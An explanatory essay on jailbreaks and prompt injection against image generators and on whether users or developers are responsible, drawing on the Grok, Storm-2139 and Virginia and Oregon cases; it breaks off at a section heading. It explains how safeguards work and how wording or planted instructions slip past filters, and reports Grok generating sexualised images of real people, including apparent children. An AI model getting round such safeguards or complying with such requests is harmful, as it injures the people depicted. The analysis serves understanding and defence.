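# Jailbreaks and prompt injection against image generators, and who is responsible when they succeed

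## How image generators refuse requests, and what it means to get around a refusal

An image generator makes or edits pictures from a written request, sometimes together with a picture that the user uploads. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are among the best known. The company that builds an image generator is its developer, and it usually also runs the system as an online service. Developers prohibit certain pictures, such as sexual images of real people, and add safeguards to stop the system from making them. People get past safeguards in two main ways. A user may find wording that produces a prohibited picture, or someone else may plant an instruction in material that the system reads. People have long disagreed about who is responsible for the resulting pictures.

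Prohibited content varies by developer. Midjourney holds its images to a PG-13 standard, named after the American film rating that cautions parents of children under 13 (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *PLA*). OpenAI tests its system against sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, and other content, including compromising depictions of real people. Non-consensual intimate images, which are nude or sexual pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, fall into more than one of these categories.

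### One request, from the user to the picture

OpenAI's documentation for programmers includes a harmless example request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The request goes first to a chat model, a language model such as GPT-6 Astra, which does not draw. The chat model determines whether the message calls for a picture, and whether to make a new one or edit one already in the conversation. It then rewrites the request, a step called prompt rewriting that OpenAI uses to get better pictures. In the example, the new text puts the scarf on the otter, where the original left open which animal wore it, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a heartwarming style. Programmers can also skip the chat model and send a prompt directly to the picture model, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide.

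A prompt filter reads the request before the generator makes a picture, and may block it. The simplest kind compares the request with a list of forbidden words. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on attacks against image generators, also lists classifiers trained on labelled text and language models that judge the request as a whole. Some filters rewrite an unsafe request instead of rejecting it. Developers commonly put the prompt filter first because reading a sentence takes much less computing than drawing a picture and then inspecting it.

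The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for a version it released in September 2026, describes two such checks. (Version 2.6 followed on 4 November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.) A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies. A second model, trained to reason about intent and OpenAI's content rules, then monitors all text and pictures entering the image tool. Since it works on what reaches the tool, it presumably reads the rewritten prompt as well as the user's own words. The system also examines an uploaded picture and its instruction together. This matters for edits because a harmless holiday photograph and a harmless request to change someone's clothes may together amount to undressing a real person.

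If the request passes, the system converts its words into numbers that the image generator can use. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. A component called the text encoder splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and finds each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding vector, a long list of numbers. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and the sequence of vectors steers each step toward a picture that fits the request.

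The prompt filter and the generator therefore process the same sentence in different ways. A word list catches only words, while the generator responds to vectors, so two sentences with hardly a word in common can lead it to much the same picture. *Mind the Gap* takes its title from this discrepancy, and many attacks depend on it.

Developers can also work on the generator itself. OpenAI filters its training data to reduce explicit material. Other developers and researchers use concept erasure, which changes the model's parameters or drawing process to stop it from producing a certain kind of content. Zheng et al. and Lyu et al. caution that erasure often leaves the model with some ability to produce that content and can spoil harmless pictures.

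The last safeguard is the image checker, which inspects the finished picture and may withhold it. Stable Diffusion's checker returns a black image instead. OpenAI's monitor examines the picture before the user sees it, and if it blocks the picture, a programmer receives an error message. According to OpenAI, the message shows whether the block came at the input or the output, and may include a broad category such as harassment or violence. OpenAI's example of a request to refuse is a poster humiliating a coworker. The company leaves more detailed labels and scores out of the message, which is a sensible precaution because attackers can learn from refusals. In the setting that Zheng and colleagues study, the attacker sees only the returned pictures and rejection messages, and uses them to improve the next attempt.

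OpenAI lets businesses that build their own products on its image models choose between standard filtering and a less restrictive setting. People using these products may not know which setting applies.

### What a downloaded model leaves out

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. The download includes the text encoder and the generator, because the model cannot make images without them. Most of the steps above run on the developer's computers, so they are not included. Someone who runs a downloaded model therefore faces no company chat model, prompt filter or monitor, and has no account that the developer could close.

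A model may also come with an image checker, as Stable Diffusion does. Zheng and colleagues describe such filters as add-ons that don't alter the core model, so a user can remove the filter and generate images as before. Lyu and colleagues needed to see what a blocked request would have produced, so they generated the image with an auxiliary model that had no safeguards.

Concept erasure is harder to remove because it is part of the parameters, but a person with the files can keep training the model. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate level of attack, open only to people with full access to the generator.

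Switching off the checker on one's own machine removes the mechanism that refuses requests, so it isn't a way of getting around a refusal. Researchers still use open-weight models to study how safeguards fail. Zheng and colleagues tested their attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo as well as on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Results from an open-weight model apply to that model with whatever filters the researchers chose to attach, and may not carry over to a commercial service.

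### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a request worded to make the system produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose a drawing service for small children prohibits dragons, and its prompt filter blocks the word "dragon". A child asks for an enormous winged lizard that breathes fire, and gets a dragon. The request gets through because the filter checks only for the word, while the rule prohibits any picture of a dragon.

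Liu and colleagues put the attacker's aim in mathematical form. The attacker searches for an input x that makes the harmfulness of the output as high as possible, on the condition that the visible offensiveness of x itself stays below a threshold:

maximise S_harm(M(x)), subject to S_tox(x) < ε

Here M(x) is the model's output for x, S_harm measures how harmful that output is, S_tox measures how offensive the input looks, and ε is the S_tox level at which the input would attract attention. The child's request has an S_tox near zero, but the model still produces a dragon.

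In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page or a picture, and the system follows them. For example, suppose a baker asks a chat model for a poster and tells it to take the opening hours from the bakery's website. A prankster has hidden a line on that site telling any AI system to put a purple elephant in every picture, so the poster shows the right hours and a purple elephant. The trick can work because a language model receives the user's request and the text of the web page together, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the material.

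OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that brings live web search results into image generation. This gives outside text a way into the process, but the card's description is not evidence that anyone has exploited that opening.

In a jailbreak, the user wants the prohibited picture, usually knows that the service would refuse it, and goes to some trouble to get it anyway. If the picture shows a real person, that person is the victim. In a prompt injection, the user wanted something else, and the attacker is a stranger who may never use the service. The user may be the victim, or one of several, but the request and the picture are in the user's account, so a developer looking only at its own records could easily mistake the user for the attacker.

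The same technique can be a jailbreak or a prompt injection, depending on what the user intends. Liu and colleagues mention that harmful text a filter would catch can get through when it arrives as a picture. A user who makes and uploads such a picture to get a forbidden result is jailbreaking, while a user who finds the same file online and uploads it for an innocent purpose is the victim of a prompt injection.

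### When an attack counts as a success

Researchers who test safeguards need a rule for deciding whether an attack worked. Zheng and colleagues set three conditions. The safeguards must let the request and the picture through. The picture must match what the attacker originally wanted. And the picture must in fact be harmful, meaning of a prohibited kind. If t is the request the attacker would have made openly, p the disguised wording and M(p) the picture that results, the conditions are:

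- C(p, M(p)) = 1, where C stands for the safeguards and 1 means that they pass both the wording and the picture;
- f(M(p), t) ≥ τ₁, where f measures how closely the picture matches the original request;
- S(M(p)) ≥ τ₂, where S scores how harmful the picture is.

The researchers choose the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and lowering either one makes more of the same pictures count as successes. In the children's drawing service, a refusal fails the first condition. If the child wanted a dragon guarding a castle, a picture of a dragon eating a cake may fail the second, and a picture of a plain lizard fails the third.

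Lyu and colleagues use slightly different criteria. Their attacker must avoid every word on the prompt filter's list, get the picture past the image checker, and keep the sensitive meaning of the original request. Harmfulness has no separate test because it is part of that meaning. The two versions agree on most cases. Neither fully measures how well a safeguard protects people, because an attacker who seeks one prohibited picture and receives a different prohibited picture has failed under both, even though the safeguard has failed too.

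The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited picture, under a stated rule for counting attempts and judging pictures. The counting rule can change the rate a great deal. In an invented example, a tester writes 20 prompts to make the children's service draw dragons and submits each prompt twice. Each submission asks for three pictures, so the test covers 120.

| What counts as one attempt | Attempts | Attempts with at least one dragon | Attack success rate |
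|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| One batch of three pictures | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| One prompt, with all its six pictures | 20 | 10 | 50% |

All three rates describe the same 24 dragons. If every picture had an independent 20% chance of being a dragon, the rate per batch would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the rate per prompt 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The invented figures are lower because some prompts produce dragons repeatedly and half never do. Successes in real tests can cluster in the same way, so converting one kind of rate into another requires the underlying counts. Leaving out refusals also changes the rate. If the service withheld 72 of the 120 pictures and the tester counted only the 48 that came back, 20% would become 50%.

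OpenAI published per-prompt results of this sort for version 2.5, using prompts it had written to produce prohibited pictures. With its more precise model, Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a prohibited picture. The last figure was 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference is not statistically significant. The most common safe outcome varied by category. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts for sexual content, whereas 87.7% of prompts for hate produced an acceptable picture. Wrongdoing had the highest rate of prohibited pictures, at 2.86%.

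OpenAI cautions that the automated labels may contain errors and that the figures do not measure how often ordinary use goes wrong, because the prompts were deliberately hard. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a determined person can reword a request after a refusal. If each try independently had a 1.09% chance of success, which is a crude assumption, a hundred tries would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one prohibited picture.

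### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose a user jailbreaks an online service, obtains a sexual picture of a colleague and posts it. Calling someone responsible for this can mean four things.

Saying that someone is responsible for a harm can mean that they caused it. Causing is a matter of fact, and several parties can cause the same harm. The picture would not have spread if the user had not requested it, if the developer had not offered a system able to draw it, or if the website had not carried it. The developer is still one of the causes even though the user typed the words.

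Calling someone responsible can mean that they deserve blame, which depends on what they knew or should have foreseen and whether they could reasonably have acted otherwise. The baker with the elephant poster helped cause the elephant but deserves no blame for it. The user in the colleague's case has no such excuse. Whether the developer has one depends on facts such as how much skill the jailbreak took and whether anyone had warned the company.

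Responsibility can also mean owing compensation or a penalty, which lawyers call liability. Lyu and colleagues write that misuse of image generators has serious legal and reputational consequences for both developers and end-users. Liability and blame often go together, but not always. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the damage its defective product causes even if it took every reasonable care. A person may also behave disgracefully in a way that no statute covers.

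Finally, a party can have a duty to repair, which may mean taking the picture down, fixing the safeguard or helping the colleague. This duty depends heavily on who can do the repair. The user can delete the post but can't change the prompt filter. The developer can change the filter for everyone, and may have to do so even if nobody could fairly have blamed it for the first failure. It may therefore be true both that the user is to blame and that the developer must fix the system.

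## The view that the user is responsible

Developers usually hold that a user who jailbreaks an image generator is responsible for the picture, and some have taken such users to court. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok also creates and edits images, sued two of them in the summer of 2026. (xAI was renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, that year, but reports of its lawsuits mostly use the older name.) The view has a good deal in its favour, because a sexual picture of a real person rarely comes about by chance. Someone picked the victim, often found an ordinary photograph to upload, and asked for the result.

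### The argument

The full argument has six premises:

1. The user chose the content. The system would have drawn a kitchen or a cat just as readily, and it drew a sexual picture of a particular person because the user asked for one.
2. The user knew that the service forbids such pictures, either from its terms or from an earlier refusal.
3. The user accepted those terms in order to use the service.
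4. The user took deliberate steps to defeat a safeguard.
5. A person who knowingly chooses a harmful result, and deliberately gets past a barrier to reach it, is responsible for that result.
6. The maker of a general-purpose tool is not responsible for what such a person does with it.

Therefore the user is responsible for the picture, and the developer is not.

On this view, the deliberate steps users take to get a picture are the main reason to blame them. Someone who gets an unwelcome picture from a clumsy request may only have chosen the wrong words, but someone who rewrites a refused request until the picture appears could have stopped at each refusal. How easy the rewriting was makes no difference, just as a weak lock does not excuse a burglar.

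This also limits where the argument applies. Grok complied with requests to undress people in the winter of 2025–26, as *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* (Delouya, 2026) reported, and users who got a picture just by asking had not defeated any safeguard. They may well deserve blame for what they asked for. But the argument as it stands covers only jailbreaks, and a service that complies at once gives its users some reason to think it allows the request.

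The first five premises are compatible with the developer also being responsible, because two parties can be responsible for the same harm. The conclusion that the developer is not responsible depends on the premise about tools, and the natural way to defend that premise is to compare image generators with image-editing software.

### The comparison with image-editing software

For decades people have been able to use programs such as Adobe Photoshop to put one person's face on another person's naked body. When someone does this, most people blame the user. Few would say that Adobe should have prevented it, because the program carries out the user's edits and has many harmless uses. xAI describes Grok as the same kind of tool. In its August complaint, the company repeatedly calls Grok "a powerful, neutral generative artificial intelligence tool" and attributes every image to "the user's prompts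 and directions", according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026).

People who hold this view can argue that making an act easier is different from doing it, even though an image generator takes far less skill than Photoshop. When phone cameras made it easier to photograph strangers in secret, the blame stayed with the person taking the photo. U.S. lawmakers also left the technology itself alone for some time. Fortune (2026) reported that Minnesota, which passed its law in May 2026, was the first state to try to outlaw tools that create fake nude images of real people.

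The comparison with Photoshop is right about purpose, since in both cases the user picks the victim and decides to humiliate them, but it is weaker about who makes the picture. A Photoshop user has to find the naked body, cut it out and blend it in, while an image generator supplies the body, using what it learned from training data that the developer selected. An online service can also reject or reword the request. One service may refuse a request that another fulfills, so the user's prompt cannot fully explain any image.

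xAI's own account is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral tool. The company says that the photographer used "adversarial" prompts to get around Grok's safety filters. A traditional editing program has no such filters, and a company that screens requests has taken on some of the work of judging them. Defenders of the tool argument have a fair reply to this. A shopkeeper who fits a lock does not become the burglar's accomplice when it fails, and if adding safeguards weakened a company's defence, companies would have a reason to remove them. The reply shows that having safeguards should not count against a developer. It leaves open how good they have to be.

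The comparison with Adobe works best for an open-weight model that someone runs at home, because the model's developer, like Adobe, never sees the request. The companies that have sued users run online services, for which the comparison works least well.

### xAI's suits against Grok users

Musk stated xAI's position in a January 2026 post on X, his social network, where people can also use Grok. He wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the "same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* quotes the post, and a screenshot of it opens xAI's first complaint against a user. The comparison is reasonable as a statement about users, since posting an abusive picture made with Grok does much the same harm as posting one from elsewhere. But it also treats xAI as only a host, which is less apt because Grok makes the picture,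 whereas an uploader already has it.

The company filed that complaint on 14 July 2026 against Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and worded his requests to defeat Grok's safeguards, in breach of terms that forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children. The case is before Judge Reed O'Connor in the Wichita Falls Division of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). xAI wants unspecified damages, a permanent ban on Harwood using Grok, and an order that he cover whatever it has to pay in lawsuits brought by his alleged victims.

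According to CNA's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026), the complaint also reports 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material) and at least 244 arrests in 2026. These are xAI's own numbers, and a suspension does not prove that the account obtained a prohibited picture. Still, they suggest that the company is serious about pursuing individual users. Tens of thousands of suspensions in about half a year also make it difficult to treat misuse as the work of a few unusual people.

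*xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes xAI's suit against Harwood as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over the output of its own system. Microsoft had already sued people who made pictures with its service, but they had allegedly got in with stolen credentials, so Harwood seems to be the first ordinary account holder to face such a suit. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt that xAI was suing someone for using the tool in a way the company itself had enabled, and that Musk had joked about such edits when they became popular.

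In August xAI sued Russell Bloodworth, a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police arrested him on 10 June, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026), and accuse him of using Grok to turn photographs of children, many of them his clients, into sexual images. He has pleaded not guilty to more than 200 charges. xAI alleges that he opened four Grok accounts in March and that, between 30 March and 30 April, he uploaded ordinary photographs and kept trying until he got past the safeguards. It claims he breached its terms and asks the court to make him pay the cost of defending the lawsuits families have brought against it, and any later ones over the same conduct. It also asks the court to bar him permanently from opening another account. PetaPixel reported the suit on 24 August without naming the court. Both of xAI's suits were at an early stage that summer, and the allegations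 were untested.

The demand for costs relies on an indemnification clause, a promise in the terms that the user will cover xAI's losses if the user's conduct leads to claims against the company. The clause only matters if other people can sue xAI over the pictures, and it shifts the cost to the user only as far as the user can pay. Suppose a court orders xAI to pay a family $1 million and then orders the photographer to repay the company. If he has $50,000 left, xAI bears the other $950,000.

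### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's case involves theft as well as broken terms. In July 2024 its staff found that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. An API key is a secret string of characters that identifies a paying customer when a program sends requests to a service. This one gave access to Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers businesses OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. More stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

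Microsoft traced the activity to a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network's members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the pictures. The keys belonged to customers who had left them exposed on a public platform. The tools let people use the service without their own account and hid what they were doing, and Microsoft says the network made thousands of harmful images. Some users kept revising blocked requests and shared methods with one another, so the network allegedly got past both the check on who was sending a request and the safeguards on what the request could produce.

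In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The court let the company seize a website that their network relied on. When the filings became public in January, some members blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February, names four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois for the time being, to avoid complicating any criminal case.

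In its complaint, Microsoft seeks damages and court orders under several laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (which covers unauthorised access to computers), the copyright law's ban on breaking technical protections, and a federal law against organised criminal enterprises. It also claims trademark violations and interference with its property and contracts.

In its latest known update, published on 8 May 2025, Microsoft reported no judgment. It said it was referring other people to law enforcement agencies in the United States and abroad, and would add defendants as it identified them.

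Theft of access makes this a stronger case than one against a person using their own account. Someone who signs in to their own Grok account has xAI's permission, so the company's complaint is mainly that they broke a promise about how they would use it. Someone who uses a stolen key never had permission, so Microsoft can rely on laws against intrusion, which apply whether or not the intruder agreed to anything. The pictures matter little to that claim, and Microsoft is suing three of the unidentified defendants for gaining access unlawfully even though they do not appear to have made any prohibited content.

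Theft also makes intent easier to prove. A user with a legitimate account can say that they misunderstood the rules or were testing the system, but it is hard to use a stranger's key by accident. And the theft harmed the customers whose keys the network used.

The case is therefore good evidence that people who steal access are responsible for what they do with it, but much weaker evidence about ordinary jailbreakers, who use a paid or free account and find wording that gets past the safeguards.

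### What the terms of service assign to users

A company's case that ordinary account holders are responsible rests largely on its terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as of 6 November 2025, but not those of xAI. Two people answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled any disagreements.

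All six companies make the user solely responsible for ensuring that the input and output follow the rules. They also make the user liable for both, particularly if a third party complains, and none accepts liability itself. Every company except Google expressly forbids jailbreaking. All six reserve the right to suspend or close the user's account if the output breaks the rules, but none explains how a user can control what the model produces.

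Pandit and colleagues find this view unreasonable. A picture depends on the user's request, but also on a model that only the company controls and on the company's standing instructions to it, called system prompts. They argue that nobody can say for certain that a given prohibited output came from the user's input alone. The user can only change the request and try again. They cite Grok as a recent example, noting that X insisted only users were responsible for what Grok produced.

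This objection is strongest for people who did not want the prohibited picture. A parent who asks for a beach scene and gets an indecent one had no practical way to prevent it, yet the terms make that parent solely responsible for the output. The objection is much weaker for a jailbreaker, who may not know how the model works but controlled it well enough to get the forbidden picture.

The study also considers whether the terms are lawful under EU consumer law. That law treats a term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that these terms may meet that test, but this is an academic reading, not a court ruling. Even if a court struck out such a clause, a jailbreaker would escape only the company's contractual claim. The person in the picture could still sue, and prosecutors could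 still bring charges.

### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract generally binds only the people who make it. xAI's terms can settle matters between the company and a Grok user, but the person in the picture did not make the request and may never have used the service. Potts Law Firm (2026) announced in July that a family in the Bentonville case is suing xAI and X Corp. in a federal court in Arkansas for emotional distress and loss of privacy. Their daughter's photographer accepted xAI's terms, but that did not waive her claims or her parents'. The British MP Jess Asato likewise relies on privacy and data-protection law in her claim against xAI, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

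Responsibility is less clear when the person depicted also has an account. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexual images of her that Grok had made at other people's request. The next day xAI sued her in Texas for $75,000. It argued that she had accepted its terms and so had to bring any dispute in the courts of Tarrant County. Fortune (2026) reported St. Clair's answer that the terms do not apply because her claim concerns images made without her consent, not her own use of the platform.

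By April, St Clair had asked the Texas court to dismiss the suit as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), which lists Judge O'Connor as the judge there as well. xAI has asked for the case to continue.

xAI has raised a similar argument against other plaintiffs. It says that three X users each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts through June, which the terms count as consent, KQED reported. Their lawyers reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and changed its terms during the lawsuit. One of the three opened his account in March 2009, years before Grok existed.

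The clauses in dispute determine where the plaintiffs may sue, so a win for xAI would not make St. Clair responsible for a picture that a stranger requested. xAI has no contract with people who have no account, such as most of the children in a school photographer's files.

### Blame for the user and blame for the company

Blaming the user more does not mean blaming the developer less. In the Storm-2139 case, customers had carelessly left their keys in public view. That carelessness does not excuse the people accused of taking the keys, and the customers remain at fault for it. Microsoft blocked the methods that the network had used and strengthened its safeguards, while still blaming the network for the pictures.

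The same separation applies to xAI's account of the photographer. The company says it identified the activity and reported it on 23 April, leading to his arrest. In its complaint, it dates his uploads and prompts from 30 March to 30 April. If both statements are right, he could still use Grok for up to a week after xAI reported him. xAI may have had a good reason, such as not yet having linked a second account to him or not wanting to alert him during an investigation. But that reason would concern xAI's conduct, and evidence about the photographer's intentions cannot establish it.

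Techdirt quotes another suit against xAI, in which a plaintiff from Wyoming says that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photograph taken when she was 11. According to the suit, xAI sent only the original photograph to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address information that would have helped to identify him. If that is true, xAI is to blame for the delay in finding her stepfather, though he is to blame for the images.

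## The view that the developer is responsible

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok, and neither state named a user as a defendant. Both states attribute the sexual images Grok made of real people to choices the companies made before anyone typed a request. People who blame developers usually also blame users for the images they requested, but they hold the developer responsible for running a system that made such images in great numbers.

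### The argument

Step by step, the case goes like this:

1. The developer decided what the system can do. It selected the training data, the features and the safeguards.
2. It could foresee that some people would use the system to make sexual images of real people.
3. It profits when people use the system, whatever they use it for.
4. It is the only party that can change the system for everyone.
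5. It could have prevented much of the harm at a reasonable cost.
6. A party that creates a foreseeable risk for others, profits from it and could reduce it at a reasonable cost, but doesn't, is responsible for the harm that follows, even when someone else performs the final act.

Therefore the developer, along with the user, is responsible for the harm that it could reasonably have prevented.

The choice of training data matters because an image generator can replace someone's clothes with a body only if it learned what bodies look like from its training pictures. Removing explicit pictures from the data, as OpenAI tries to do, makes a system worse at this. The premise about control is true of online services, but a developer can't change a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

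The hardest step to accept is that a company can be responsible for what somebody else did on purpose, but courts have sometimes accepted it. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder had assaulted in a hallway. The landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline, and tenants could not secure the shared hallways themselves. Similarly, the developer of an online image generator knows of earlier misuse, and the people harmed by it cannot secure the generator themselves. However, the tenant had a lease with the landlord, while a person shown in a generated image may never have dealt with the developer.

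The premises also support different kinds of responsibility. Control is enough to create a duty to repair, whoever is to blame. Profit is mainly a reason to make the company pay. Blame depends on what the company could foresee and whether it passed up a reasonable precaution. The Grok events provide much of the evidence on both.

### Grok's photo editing, from December 2025 to March 2026

In May 2025, users were already having Grok edit ordinary photographs of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie. The practice spread after xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December, a date that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) attributes to Virginia's complaint. Because the editing tools were now built into X, a stranger could take a photograph from someone's post, have Grok alter it and post the result there without using another program.

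By the end of the month many X users were making such requests under women's photographs, and Grok was posting the edited pictures in reply. On 1 January Musk asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and the next day he joked about a picture of a toaster that Grok had put in one. Neither picture showed a person who hadn't consented, but his posts make it difficult to argue that the company's owner didn't know what people were using the feature for.

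The company then imposed limits in stages:

- On 9 January X stopped Grok's account from posting generated images in reply to people without a paid subscription. Non-subscribers could still use X's "Edit image" feature and Grok's separate app and website.
- On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people into revealing clothing. The block on generating such pictures applied "where it's illegal", according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*, and the separate app and website could still make them.
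- By 19 March only paying subscribers could use Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, on the website and app as well.

Two of these three steps changed who could make a request, and only the January announcement concerned which pictures Grok would make. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) likewise argues that, even with a paywall, the tool still needs a way to determine which edits to allow.

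### How many images

Four groups tried to measure the problem while it was going on, and they counted different things. Reuters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis, some of which may have failed. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About 2%, or some 400 images, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but only 30 of them showed young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Those 30 are 0.15% of the sample, so the often-repeated 2% is not a rate of sexualised images of children.

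The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked Grok's output for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and calculated that it was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined.

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit that X sued in 2023 over earlier research. CCDH estimated that Grok made and posted about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Over those eleven days, that averages about 11,400 images an hour, with one appearing to show a child every 41 seconds. The hourly rate is well above Oh's, though different definitions and dates could account for much of the gap.

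CCDH extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on about 100 pictures that reviewers saw, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. The total of three million is much more reliable because it rests on thousands of sampled pictures. The states also rely on CCDH's finding that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children it identified were still public a week or more later. The Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon AG suit against Grok to protect children* (2026) repeats this figure. Thirty percent would be about 30 pictures, so the finding is serious but only a rough guide to the rest.

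The three million images also do not all show people who objected. "Sexualised" covers revealing clothing as well as nudity, and an image can be sexualised without showing a real person. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* rightly cautions that the number is not a confirmed count of illegal images. On 14 January, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. CCDH's estimate does not directly contradict him, because his statement covers only nude images and a sexualised picture of a child need not be nude.

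All of these counts cover only what happened in public. AI Forensics also recovered about 800 items made on Grok's separate website and app, and judged that almost 10% were sexual material showing people who looked very young. The items were not a random sample, so the 10% is weak evidence about the app as a whole, but it does suggest that counts taken on X missed some of the worst material.

Many of the requests on X were plain. Users publicly named the person in the photograph and the clothes they wanted, and Grok produced the image. These users had no refusal to get around, so xAI can't blame the safeguards' failure on their ingenuity.

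### What xAI could foresee, and what it gained

Programs that undress people in photographs had been on sale in the big app stores since at least 2023, and press reports had described the practice on Grok for seven months before the surge. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* quotes an earlier remark by Musk that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". An article on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, adds that more than thirty public-interest and technology groups had raised concerns about Grok's safety design months earlier. That warning is the weakest evidence here, because the groups wrote to the White House and about Grok's safety in general. The other warnings are enough to show that a company putting photo editing into a social network full of photographs of real people could foresee what some users would ask for.

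Virginia goes further and alleges that the company wanted the sexual content. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports the state's claims that xAI was behind its rivals in 2025 and that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the restrictions on Grok Imagine. The tool had a "spicy mode" preset designed to produce nudity. The state also says that the safety team had two or three people before the launch, and that X laid off about half of its trust-and-safety engineers in November 2025, a month before the editing tools reached everyone. The state calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reported that a January class action had already accused xAI of knowing the danger and choosing to capitalise on it.

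Allowing adult content is not wrong in itself. Musk's stated policy on 14 January was that Grok, with adult content switched on, could show the upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. A checker that sees only a finished, realistic picture would struggle to apply that rule, because imaginary and real adults may look equally real. But when a user uploads a photograph of somebody to edit, the system has good reason to suspect that the person exists. Refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph would inconvenience swimwear shops and people editing their own holiday pictures, but that seems a minor drawback. This is the best evidence for the premise that xAI passed up a reasonable precaution.

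The company's instructions to Grok also support this view. Virginia quotes published system prompts telling Grok to "assume good intent" and stating that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a child. These instructions are defensible for a chatbot, since most people who mention a girl mean no harm. But when Grok edits photographs, they settle every doubt in favour of the person making the request and against the person in the picture.

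The evidence on profit is weaker than the evidence on foresight. Virginia says that X's revenue from in-app purchases rose 18% in a single day after the January paywall, and that charging for the tool did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable". We can't tell from a one-day rise what the new subscribers wanted or whether they stayed. A paywall can also be some safeguard, because a payment card helps police find its owner. Still, the premise only requires that xAI profits from use in general, and a company that sells subscriptions to an image tool plainly does. Profit adds little to blame, though, since a charity that gave away the same tool with the same knowledge would be about as much at fault.

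### The Virginia and Oregon suits

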